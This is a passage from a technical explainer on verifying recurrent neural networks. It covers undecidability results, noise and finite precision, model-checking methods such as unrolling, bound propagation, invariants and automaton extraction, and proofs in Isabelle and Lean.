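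The remaining task is to show that questions about the automata are undecidable. Bollig starts from Post's correspondence problem, a word puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The puzzle gives two codes, each of which replaces every letter with a string of bits, and asks whether both codes turn some word into the same bits. Here is a small example:

| Letter | First code | Second code |
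|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 110 |
| b | 101 | 1 |

The word "ab" solves it, because both codes give 1101.

A two-state automaton can turn a bit string into a probability. Let p be the probability of being in the second state, starting at 0. Reading the bit u changes p to (u + p)/2. For the string 1101, p goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, 0.375 and finally 0.6875. In binary, 0.6875 is 0.1011, which has the same bits in reverse order after the point. Every string in Bollig's codes begins with 1, so the last binary digit is never 0 and different strings always give different probabilities.

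One automaton of this kind follows the first code and another follows the second. A third automaton tosses a fair coin to decide which of them to run, and swaps accepting and rejecting if it runs the second. If their probabilities are p and q, it accepts with probability

(p + 1 − q)/2

This is exactly 1/2 when p = q, which means the word solves the puzzle. For "ab", p and q are both 0.6875, so the result is 0.5. For "a", p is 0.5 and q is 0.375, so the result is 0.5625.

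Safety questions are usually about whether an output can reach a limit, not whether it can equal a particular number. Bollig extends the proof to limits with one more step. If the third automaton accepts an input with probability r, a fourth can accept it with probability r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only when r = 1/2. It is therefore undecidable whether any input can bring the network's output up to such a limit.

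The undecidability proof needs hidden units that can take infinitely many values. If every hidden unit outputs only 0 or 1, the question becomes decidable because the network has finitely many states. Bollig sets the proof of this as an exercise.

### Four numbers are enough

What a recurrent network will eventually do can be undecidable even when the network is small. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) construct, for every Turing machine, a ReLU network of width 4 that simulates it. Width 4 means that no hidden layer has more than four units. The network turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. It has no other input, so its behavior depends only on the starting state. The number of layers depends on the machine's program but not on the length of its tape or how long it runs.

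The first number stores the tape to the left of the head. The second stores the machine's control state in its first few digits, followed by the rest of the tape. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is a warning flag.

The flag deals with a problem that earlier constructions left open. Verification questions usually concern a whole region of starting states, such as every state within 0.01 of a given one. Almost none of the numbers in such a region encode tapes, because a code may contain only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. The network still runs on the other numbers, and one of them might reach the target by accident. The answer to the reachability question would then be "yes" even if the Turing machine never halts.

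A ReLU network cannot fix this by first converting every starting state into a valid code. There are gaps between the valid codes, and a continuous function cannot cross a gap. Over a region without holes, such as a box, it would have to produce the same code everywhere. Bournez and colleagues therefore let the network detect invalid digits instead of correcting them. If z is four times the stored number, the function

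ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − |z − 5/2|)

is zero when the leading digit is 1 or 3 and positive when it is not. At every step the flag takes the larger of its old value and this one, so it can never go down. The target region includes only states whose flag is zero.

For example, 1/3 is 0.111... in base 4, which encodes an endless tape of zeros. Here z is 4/3 and the function gives 0. By contrast, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, so its leading digit is invalid. Here z is 1/2, the flag rises to 1/2, and the run can never count as reaching the target. The network checks only the leading digit at each step, but later digits become leading ones as the simulated head moves. The network therefore checks every digit that the machine reads, before the machine reads it.

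With this construction, the difficulty of reachability depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

| Limit on the number of steps | Reachability at width 4 |
|---|---|
| Written as a tally | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

The evidence for a "yes" answer is an activation pattern that covers every ReLU at every step, so it can be exponentially long when the step limit is written in binary. The starting region contains every possible tape, so some starting state reaches the target exactly when the Turing machine accepts some tape within the limit. Deciding this is as hard as any problem in NP, or in NEXP when the limit is in binary.

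The undecidable case starts from a single valid code, so it doesn't depend on the flag. The flag matters for the two bounded cases, where the starting region contains infinitely many states that are not codes.

Limiting width therefore does little to make verification easier. According to Bournez and colleagues, networks of width 1 can be verified in polynomial time, and the complexity at width 2 is open. They also extend the first row of the table to tanh, sigmoid and other smooth functions at width 6, for questions that allow a small tolerance in the output. With a binary limit, their method would need doubly exponential precision, and the complexity of that case is also open.

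### A network and its environment

A feedforward network gains a memory when its outputs affect its later inputs, as when it steers a car. Engineers call this a closed loop.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study one or more networks in a closed loop with an environment they only partly observe. They prove that temporal properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable, because a finite set of linear constraints can describe all the steps together. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. The undecidability proof uses a single recurrent network and an environment that simply takes the network's action as its next state. All the computing power therefore comes from the network, and the proof relies on results by Siegelmann and Sontag and by Chen and colleagues to establish that power.

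An earlier paper by Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented a similar theorem for networks without memory. Its proof relied on using ReLUs to build the function that rounds a number down to a whole number. Hosseini and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, point out that this is impossible. The rounding function jumps at every whole number, and a finite combination of continuous functions such as ReLUs has no jumps.

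The theorem still holds, but for a different reason. Bournez and colleagues use a feedforward network whose output becomes its next input. This is the same as a memoryless network in an environment that returns the network's last action. Their base-4 codes have gaps where the earlier proof needed a discontinuity. A closed loop can therefore be undecidable even when both the network and the environment are simple, because four numbers passed back and forth between them can serve as the memory.

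### Does Rice's theorem apply to networks?

Henry Rice proved in 1951 that every property of the function a program computes, such as "it returns 0 for the input 7", is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. The halting problem is one case of this result, known as Rice's theorem. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length.

Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove the same in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* for what they call RNN machines. An RNN machine is much more than a network, so the result doesn't show that nearly every interesting question about what recurrent networks in general compute is undecidable. The machine has infinitely many registers, each of which can store a whole number of any size. Its program can set a register to zero, add or subtract 1, jump to another instruction and halt. It can also add vectors, multiply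 them by a matrix and apply ReLU to them.

The counting instructions alone can carry out any computation. To show that RNN machines are as powerful as Turing machines, Dantsin and Wolpert take an ordinary counter program and run it unchanged, apart from converting its input and output into vectors. The theorem would still hold without the matrices and ReLUs, so it is a result about programs that can call network operations.

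For ordinary recurrent networks that give an output at every step, the rule is false. For example, giving a positive output when the input is the single number 1 is a property of the function that a network computes. Some networks have this property and others don't, and we can tell which by running the network for one step. Dantsin and Wolpert's example of an undecidable property is robustness, which they define as continuity, meaning that small enough changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. A ReLU network that runs for a fixed number of steps is always continuous, so every network in that setting has the property.

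Rice's theorem applies to networks that can calculate for as long as they like, with exact numbers, before they signal that they have finished. These networks compute the same functions as Turing machines, and Siegelmann and Sontag's construction translates any Turing machine into such a network. For networks that must answer at once, each question needs its own proof of undecidability. Chen et al. and Bollig give such proofs for questions about all inputs of any length.

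### Individual networks

Undecidability is a property of a class of questions. For one network and one starting state, the answer to a reachability question is either yes or no, and a trivial program could print it. The one-number network that always stays between 0 and 2 belongs to the same broad class as Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, yet the proof that it stays within those bounds is very short.

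The problem can be undecidable even for a single network. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any other machine's program from their tape. The network that simulates a universal machine has fixed weights and a width of 4, and no algorithm can determine from which starting states it will reach its target. Excluding networks with unusual weights one by one would therefore not solve the problem unless this network was among them.

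People design the networks in these proofs by hand, but training does not rule out bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues describe an inconsistent two-layer text predictor that training would leave unchanged, because the gradient of its score on the training data is zero. This example is also contrived, since its training set contains only the text "a".

### What finite precision and noise change

Physical networks store numbers with a limited number of digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits, so the simulated machine would run out of tape after about 26 cells on each side. Reachability is therefore decidable again in principle.

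The constructions that use base-4 codes are also very sensitive to error. Removing a symbol from the tape multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of 10^−6 grows to more than 1 after ten removals, since 4^10 is 1,048,576. Digital computers avoid such growth by restoring every bit to a clean 0 or 1. Bournez and colleagues explain that this cannot work for the codes because two tapes that agree on their first m symbols have codes at most 4^−m apart, so no fixed margin separates one valid code from the next. They also state that their theorem is not about robustness, because the simulation is correct only when it starts from an exact code.

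In *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (2001), Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani studied systems in which a small disturbance can shift the state at every step. They proved that reachability is decidable for robust systems, in which a small enough disturbance doesn't change which states can be reached. The systems they studied include piecewise linear ones, and ReLU networks are also piecewise linear.

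Robustness helps because it allows a finite grid to prove safety. Divide a bounded state space into small cells, and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first has its next state in the second. Every real run follows the arrows, so if no path leads from a starting cell to a cell with a bad state, the network is safe. Every path also matches a run in which a disturbance shifts the state by at most one cell's width at the start and after each step. So if the network remains safe under some small disturbance, a fine enough grid will prove it safe. If the network is unsafe, checking longer and longer runs will eventually reveal a failure. A program that alternates between finer grids and longer runs can fail to finish only when the network is safe but the slightest disturbance would make it unsafe.

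An engineer would hardly want to certify such a network, since rounding alone could make it fail. But Asarin and Bouajjani also proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a bad state remains reachable under every disturbance, however small, so it is not always possible to recognise robustness in advance.

Manon Blanc and Olivier Bournez showed in 2024 that reachability is in PSPACE for systems that tolerate disturbances whose size can be written in polynomially many digits. The grid then has exponentially many cells, but searching it takes only polynomial memory. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen had shown in 1998 that even tiny amounts of random noise reduce networks with a bounded state to the power of finite automata, which lack the unlimited memory needed to simulate a tape.

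The disturbance has to affect the state; allowing an error in the final answer is not enough, as the gap between 0.12 and 0.25 in the text predictor shows. Bournez and colleagues likewise prove that no algorithm can estimate a width-4 network's lowest output to within just under 1/4 if the number of steps is unlimited.

They also suggest for which networks the question might be decidable. Their simulation has to expand small differences to bring later digits to the front. A non-expansive network, in which no step increases the distance between two states, cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that reachability is easier for such networks. Some designs, including deep equilibrium models, already enforce this restriction. A proof of the conjecture would give designers a condition on the weights that they could check before verifying anything else.

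The conjecture concerns networks that receive no input after the start. When a network receives new input at every step, some questions can remain undecidable even if differences shrink. In Bollig's two-state automaton, each bit halves the difference between two probabilities, yet it is undecidable whether the automata for the two codes ever agree exactly. The halving does help with approximate questions, because input before the last ten letters changes each probability by less than 0.001. A question that tolerates an error of that size therefore requires checking only finitely many input sequences.

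## What can model checkers prove about recurrent networks?

Model checkers can determine exactly whether a claim about a recurrent network holds over a fixed number of steps, though the computation required grows steeply with that number. For some networks, they can also prove a claim about all steps by finding an inductive invariant. No method can settle such claims for every recurrent network, because the general problem is undecidable.

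### Unrolling

A recurrent network that runs for k steps computes the same function as a feedforward network with k copies of its layers. The first copy takes the first input and passes its hidden state to the second copy, which also takes the second input, and so on. This replacement, called unrolling, reduces a question about the recurrent network's behavior over k steps to one about a single pass through a feedforward network.

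A solver for mixed-integer programs can then answer it. Such a program is a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable d that can only be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input is z, its output is y, and M is larger than any value in the network, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + M(1 − d), y ≤ Md

The constraints force y to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. The solver receives these constraints for every copy of the network, together with the rules of the environment and the negation of the property. It returns either a k-step run that violates the property or a proof that none exists. The answer is exact, but a network with n hidden units needs nk variables like d over k steps, so the solver may have to consider 2^(nk) activation patterns.

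Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced this method for networks that control something. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. They checked whether the pendulum could be more than a given angle to the left after a given number of steps. For one angle, the solver found a failure after three steps, in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest and the network pushes it left at each step.

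The earlier unrolling method was tested on at most eight steps. By then the program had grown from 273 variables to 4,970, even with the better of the two ways of unrolling. The method adds a newly unrolled network for every decision, with one copy for the first decision, two for the second and so on, which makes 36 copies for eight steps. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes this repetition by defining each hidden state from the one before. Eight steps then need only eight copies, although the solver still has to search through the activation patterns.

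### Bound propagation through time

Another method takes much less computation. It calculates only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, and uses the bounds at one step to calculate those at the next. The method is sound because the bounds always contain the true values. But they may also contain values that the network can't produce, and these errors can accumulate.

Hosseini and colleagues show this with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at every step. Its one remembered number, z, starts at 0:

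y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z(t) = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z(t−1))

Considered separately, y1 lies between 0 and 1, and y2 lies between 0 and 2. The difference y1 − y2 therefore seems able to reach 1, when y1 is 1 and y2 is 0. By this estimate, z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three.

z is always 0 because y1 − y2 is never positive. The difference equals −2x1 if x2 is at least x1, and −(x1 + x2) otherwise. For example, y1 can be 1 only if x2 is 1 and x1 is 0, and then y2 is also 1. Bound propagation can prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but it can only return "unknown" for the same bound after three steps.

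Better bounds slow the growth but don't stop it. The sloping line that helps with feedforward networks gives y1 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2, which preserves part of the relationship between y1 and y2. The difference between y1 and y2 is then at most 1/2, and the bound on z still grows, from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5.

The bound keeps rising because z carries over to the next step with a weight of 1, so each step keeps the old error and adds a new one. If the network halved z at every step, the crude bound would level off at 2. If it doubled z, the bound would go through 1, 3, 7 and 15.

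### Combining the two

Bounds can make the exact method faster. In the example, x1 + x2 is never negative, so the second ReLU is stable and doesn't need a 0-or-1 variable. Hosseini and colleagues try bound propagation first. If it fails, they use the bounds to remove as many of these variables as possible and pass the rest to the solver.

The comparison used a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Each of the 30 questions was whether the craft's tilt would be below one of three angles after a given number of steps, from one to ten. Bounds alone settled seven of the questions, all about the first three steps, in 0.2 seconds or less.

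| Method | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original unrolling | 7,972–8,649 s | no answer within 10,000 s |
| Recursive program | 78–84 s | 1,392–2,241 s |
| Recursive program with bounds | 50–56 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the last improvement as about tenfold, but their times at ten steps differ by a factor of about four. Even the fastest method took eight to eleven times as long for ten steps as for five. If that rate continued, 50 steps would take centuries. They also tested groups of two and four agents, each with 16 hidden units, and the time again grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

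More recent work tries to control the approximation error without a full exact search. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split a ReLU's input range at zero where the approximation loses the most precision, so that the ReLU is exact on each side. Splitting everywhere would take too long, so they estimate how much the hidden state at each step contributes to the result and split only at the most important steps. On image and pen-stroke recognition tasks, this proved more cases than the same bounds without splitting, but took longer to run. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) instead proposes a closer-fitting shape around the possible values.

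### Bounds that depend on time

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a tool that avoids unrolling the network. The tool treats the values in memory as ordinary inputs and adds the time t as another input. It then searches for bounds on the memory values that grow in proportion to t.

In one example, a network adds an input between −3 and 3 to its memory m and applies ReLU. The proposed limit is m ≤ 3(t − 1) before step t. It holds at t = 1, when m is 0. If it holds before step t, the new memory is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the limit also holds before step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

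A verifier for feedforward networks can check both parts of this argument, and the network it checks stays the same size however many steps the claim covers. The tool loosens the limit if it fails the check and tightens it if it is valid but too weak to prove the property. Finding suitable limits is harder with several memory units, because loosening one limit can invalidate the proof of another.

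This method handles the example that bound propagation could not. If z is 0 before a step, an exact check of that one step shows that it is still 0 afterwards. But limits that grow with time are too loose for memory that levels off. In the one-number network that halves its state and adds an input between 0 and 1, the tightest limit of this form is t − 1. Before step 20, it allows a value of 19, although the true value is below 2.

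Jacoby and colleagues tested the tool on six networks that identify speakers from their voices. Each had about 220 units, of which only two to eight had memory. Each test repeated one of 25 random inputs unchanged for 2 to 20 steps and checked whether changing the input values by up to 0.01 could change the network's answer. The tool reported a proof in 1,919 of the 2,850 tests and left the other 931 unresolved. On another, smaller network, it resolved a 180-step test in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had no result after 24 hours.

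### Exact sets and a disputed result

Star sets offer another exact method. A star set describes a region as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an adjustable number, with linear limits on those numbers. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes only the centre and the vectors, and a new input adds more vectors. If a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, the method splits the star in two, one for each case. All the hidden units share the same adjustable numbers, so the star preserves the relationships between them. In the example with z, the split separates x2 ≥ x1 from x2 < x1, and z is 0 in both halves.

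Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, ran this method on the small speaker network. At 20 steps, the method was about ten times as fast as unrolling. For ten of the 25 inputs, a single star was enough at every length they list. For the worst input, the number of stars rose from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, and the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The number of stars grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step. At that rate, 100 steps would need about 2 × 10^20 stars.

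*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related description, the hybrid zonotope, which covers both cases of a ReLU in one set by adding a yes-or-no variable. This avoids a long list of sets, but a solver still has to search through combinations of these variables' values to check a property. The backward analysis starts from the bad states and finds which earlier states could lead to them.

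Tran and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the earlier tool. Jacoby and colleagues had reported that the small network was robust for all 25 inputs at every length from 2 to 20, and that the unrolling tool gave the same results. But the star method found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps.

The two teams may have asked slightly different questions, which might explain some of the disagreement. The 2020 study checked whether the second-ranked label could overtake the first, while Tran and colleagues checked whether any other label could. But Tran and colleagues also found that the older tool still declared all 25 inputs robust when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, which suggests an error in the program. The logic of time-dependent limits is sound, but the 180-step result comes from this same network, so it cannot safely be treated as a record.

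Tran and colleagues also have a faster version that encloses both cases of a ReLU in a single triangle. On the six larger networks, it proved 2,463 of the 2,850 cases. For the network with two layers of two memory units, it found proofs for 23 of 25 inputs at five steps, but only 9 at twenty. Because the method is approximate, the results don't show how many of the missing proofs were due to real failures and how many to accumulated error.

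### Refuting "eventually" with a loop

All of these methods check a limited number of steps. They can prove that something eventually happens if it happens within those steps on every run, but they can't refute such a claim, because the counterexample has to be an endless run in which it never happens.

Lasso search looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. It is named for the shape of such a run, a path that leads into a loop. If the environment and the hidden state both repeat exactly, the run can follow the same loop forever without reaching the goal. The search needs exact constraints because an approximate set of states may contain a repeated state that no real run visits.

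When the state contains real numbers, a run can continue forever without reaching its goal or repeating a state. For example, a hidden value that starts at 1 and halves at every step never reaches 0 and never repeats. The search then runs to its step limit and returns no answer.

The algorithm in Hosseini and colleagues' paper can report a loop where none exists. It calculates the set of states that runs can reach at each step without meeting the goal, and reports a loop if the sets for two different steps overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. Suppose a number starts at either 0 or 1 and goes up by one at every step, and the goal is to reach 10. The possible values are 0 and 1 at the start, and 1 and 2 after one step. Both sets contain 1, so the algorithm would report that the number may never reach 10, although it always does. A correct search has to require that a single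 run is in the same state at both steps, which is easy to add to a mixed-integer program.

One experiment used lasso search to test whether three recurrent controllers would eventually swing a pendulum close to upright. The controllers had one layer of 10 units, one layer of 20 and two layers of 10. The search went up to 20 steps, and bounds alone settled none of the questions. For the two-layer controller, most questions reached the 10,000-second time limit. The pendulum can start from a range of positions, so if the program follows the printed algorithm, some of the failures it reported could be false.

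### Proving "always" with an invariant

Finding an inductive invariant is the only method here that can prove a property holds at every step when inputs can vary without limit. Hosseini and colleagues look for such an invariant in two ways.

The minimal search explores outwards from the starting states, as an ordinary model checker does, but handles sets of states at once. If it finishes, the states it has collected are the smallest invariant. In the example with z, it finishes immediately, because z starts at 0 and is still 0 after one step.

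The search can also go on forever even when a simple invariant exists. In the one-number network that halves its state, the range from 0 to 2 is an invariant. But starting from 0, the reachable range is 0 to 1 after one step, then 0 to 1.5, 0 to 1.75 and 0 to 1.875. Each step extends the range toward 2 without reaching it.

The maximal search starts with all states, whether or not they are reachable, and works out which states the network could be in after one step, two steps and so on. It stops when all the remaining states are safe. Suppose the hidden number in the same network could be anything from 0 to 100. After one step it is at most 51, after two steps at most 26.5, and after seven steps at most about 2.77. To prove that the number never exceeds 3, the search can stop there, as long as the first seven steps from the real starting state are also safe. If the claim is that the number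 never exceeds 2, the search never ends, because the upper limit gets closer to 2 but never reaches it.

The maximal search fails completely on some networks. If a network keeps its old state with a weight of 1, an unreachable starting value may affect its state forever, and the set of possible states doesn't shrink at all.

Hosseini and colleagues tried both searches on controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole had to stay within a given angle, and the cart within a given distance of the centre, forever. A controller with two layers of 16 units passed for all four angles they tried, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A controller with one layer of 16 units failed for all four, and each failure took two or three seconds to show. A controller with one layer of 32 units was much harder to check. Two of its four checks reached the time limit, and another took more than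 two hours.

The two controllers with 32 units each gave very different results, so the difficulty did not depend on size alone. The proofs apply only to a simplified model of the cart and pole, in which Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the original equations with piecewise linear approximations. A guarantee about the original equations would also have to account for the approximation error at every step.

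### Choosing the shape of the invariant

A coarser set can help the minimal search finish. In the one-number network, suppose the search rounds every upper limit up to the next multiple of 0.5. The range grows from 0–1 to 0–1.5, then to 0–1.75, which rounds to 0–2. The next step gives 0–2 again, so the search ends with a valid invariant. But if the rounding is too coarse, the set may include bad states, in which case the proof fails.

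*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) encloses all the reachable states in a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. The user chooses a template, which is a list of directions in the state space, and a solver finds how far the reachable states extend in each direction. The choice of directions lets the user control where the polyhedron is precise.

One example is a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. A box with separate limits for each car's position is too coarse, because it includes overlapping positions, which would mean a crash. An octagon also limits the difference between the positions, which rules out a crash, but the set never stops changing because both cars keep driving forward. A template that tracks only the distance between the cars solves both problems.

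They trained several controllers for each task, and the method proved many of them safe for unlimited time:

| Task | Controllers proved safe | Average steps until an invariant appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 11 of 11 | 203 (octagons), 237 (boxes) |
| Following a car | 20 of 22 | 467 |
| Following a car, with sensor errors up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 |
| Balancing a pole, 0.02-second steps | 3 of 6 | 100 |
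| Balancing a pole, 0.001-second steps | 4 of 6 | 27 |

For the pole, the sets enclose the true sine and cosine values, so the proofs cover the nonlinear equations. But a failure to find a proof doesn't mean a controller is unsafe, and the procedure may never finish.

These controllers were feedforward networks. The state consisted of two to six physical quantities, such as speed and angle, and people knew which combinations mattered. The hidden units of a recurrent network don't come out of training with known meanings like these, so choosing a template is harder. A Lyapunov function can also provide the shape of an invariant, because the states where the function stays below a fixed value form one.

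### Extracting an automaton

When the inputs are letters or other symbols, a tool can build a small finite automaton that imitates the network and check the automaton instead. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider et al., 2020) does this for networks that accept or reject sequences. It describes the property as a second automaton, which accepts every sequence the network is allowed to accept.

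One tool uses Dana Angluin's learning algorithm, which feeds chosen sequences to the network and builds an automaton that matches the network's outputs on those sequences. A model checker then looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the property forbids. If it finds one, the tool runs the network on that sequence. If the network also accepts it, the tool has found a real error. Otherwise, the automaton was wrong, and the algorithm uses the sequence to improve it.

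If the automaton satisfies the property, the tool still has to check whether the network does anything the automaton doesn't. It tests random sequences, and any disagreement leads to another round of learning. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds, but this result is only statistical. With the settings in the experiments, there is at least a 99.95% chance that fewer than 0.05% of random sequences expose forbidden behaviour. The tool can easily miss an error that appears only on a rare long sequence.

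The experiments used LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network with extra units that control what it remembers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata with up to 30 states, trained a network to imitate each one, and checked 138 properties. Each network had 20 hidden units per layer for every state of its automaton, so the largest could have 600 per layer.

| Method | Properties with an error found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
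|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Random testing found the most errors, but its counterexamples were ten times as long and less informative about what had gone wrong. The automaton can also reveal a pattern behind an error. One network wrongly accepted the sequence *abcee*. The automaton had a loop for *abce*, and the network made the same mistake when *abce* was repeated any number of times from 1 to 100 before the final *e*. The tool found such patterns in 81 of the 109 cases.

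### Comparison with networks in use

The sizes in these experiments depend heavily on the kind of guarantee:

| Experiment | Hidden units | Steps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues | 16 | 8 | exact |
| Lunar lander, Hosseini and colleagues | 64 | 10 | exact |
| Speaker recognition, Tran and colleagues | up to 8 | 20 | sound but incomplete |
| Cart and pole, Hosseini and colleagues | 32 | unlimited | proof for a simplified environment |
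| Random automata, Khmelnitsky and colleagues | up to 600 per layer | any number | statistical |

The longest finite horizon in these studies is about 20 steps, apart from the disputed 180-step result, and the largest hidden state for which they give an exact answer has 64 numbers. Jacoby and colleagues note that real applications can run for hundreds of steps. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most methods for recurrent networks still check robustness over a fixed number of steps, and that precise invariants for nonlinear networks remain hard to compute.

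Recurrent networks outside verification research can be far larger. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a recurrent layer of 4,096 units and made about 20,000 decisions per game. Unrolling the network over one game would produce about 82 million hidden-unit copies, compared with 640 in the ten-step lunar lander test. The 2.8-billion-weight version of Mamba, a state space language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, carries about five million numbers from one step to the next.

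## What can theorem provers prove about neural networks?

The main obstacle for a theorem prover is finding an inductive invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad states. Long runs and infinite state spaces are less of an obstacle, because induction covers a run of any length.

### A true bound that is not inductive

A recurrent network might have three hidden numbers, u, v and w, which all start at 0, and take inputs x(t) that all lie between 0 and 1.

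u(t+1) = ReLU(0.9 u(t) + x(t))

v(t+1) = ReLU(0.89 v(t) + x(t))

w(t+1) = ReLU(u(t) − v(t))

The claim that w never exceeds 1 is true because u and v receive the same inputs and decay at almost the same rate. The gap between them is widest when every input is 1. In that case, u approaches 10 and v approaches 9.09, so the gap approaches 0.91.

Induction on the claim alone fails because the state u = 5, v = 0, w = 0 satisfies the claim, but at the next step w is 5, which violates it. Although no run reaches that state, the proof has to exclude it.

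The obvious repair is to add that u − v is at most 1, which keeps the next value of w at or below 1. But this new statement isn't inductive either. If u is 101 and v is 100, the gap grows from 1 to 1.9 in one step. To exclude such states, the proof also needs a limit on v, and v ≤ 10 works. The next value of v is then at most 0.89 × 10 + 1 = 9.9, and the next gap is

0.9u − 0.89v = 0.9(u − v) + 0.01v ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

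The complete invariant is that u and v are not negative, v ≤ 10, u − v ≤ 1 and w ≤ 1. A proof assistant can check it almost instantly.

Separate limits on each unit would not have been enough. Since u can come close to 10 and v can be 0, those limits alone would not rule out a gap of nearly 10. The right constants also depend on the weights. An invariant of the same form can prove that w never exceeds 0.91 only if its limit on v is between about 9.091 and 9.1.

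If an engineer had designed this network with a weight of 0.9 in both places, the invariant would be easy to guess, because u would always equal v and w would always be 0. Training tends to produce nearly equal weights instead, such as 0.9 and 0.89. The people who supplied nine extra invariants for the locking algorithm could work from an understanding of why it was correct. Brucker and Stell (2025) point out in *Formalizing Neural Networks* that the tools for certifying critical systems rely on human-readable program code, which a trained network lacks. A network with 128 hidden units has 8,128 pairs of units whose difference might matter, and the relationship a proof needs may involve many units at once.

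### Networks in Isabelle

To prove anything about a network in a proof assistant, someone must first define the network in the assistant's logic. Brucker and Stell (2023) did this for feedforward networks in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*. Their tool imports networks trained in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, and they compare the imported version's outputs with the original's on test data.

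One of Brucker and Stell's examples is a network that classifies 2 × 2 greyscale images as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 3 outputs. They prove in Isabelle that the whole calculation reduces to a short formula, which adds up the four pixel values (white is 0 and black is 1) with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The four possible lines give sums of 3, 12, 5 and 10. The network reports a line if the sum is within 0.5 of one of these numbers, and no line otherwise.

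These ranges don't overlap, so exactly one output is 1 for every possible picture, including the infinitely many shades of grey. Brucker and Stell also prove that both lines of one orientation keep their label even if every pixel is off by up to 0.04. This limit could hardly be higher, because errors of 0.05 in the two white pixels could raise the first sum from 3 to 3.6, outside its range.

This proof is much easier than most would be, because few trained networks reduce to a formula with only whole numbers. It also doesn't establish that the labels are right. Brucker and Stell show a picture that the network labels as a horizontal line, although a person would very likely see no line in it.

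Other formal proofs cover whole classes of networks. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves the universal approximation theorem in Isabelle. This theorem states that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a particular trained network has them.

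Some general proofs cover networks with memory. In a Hopfield network, each unit has two possible values, and the weight between any two units is the same in both directions. *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) formalises arguments about the energy of such networks in Lean. The energy is a number calculated from the network's state. It never rises when the units update one at a time, which is why the network settles. The argument works for any symmetric weights, so it doesn't require searching for an invariant for each set of trained weights. The recurrent networks in common use don't have this symmetry.

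### Checking a verifier's answer

A theorem prover can also check the results of a faster program that nobody has proved correct. Network verifiers are large programs, and a bug or rounding error can make them certify a false claim. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes proving a whole verifier correct as close to infeasible. It instead presents a small program that checks the evidence for each answer from Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks.

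If Marabou finds a bad input, the evidence is the input itself, and anyone can run the network on it. Evidence that no bad input exists is more complicated. In an example from their paper, the inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

a = ReLU(2x1 + x2), b = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = 2b − a

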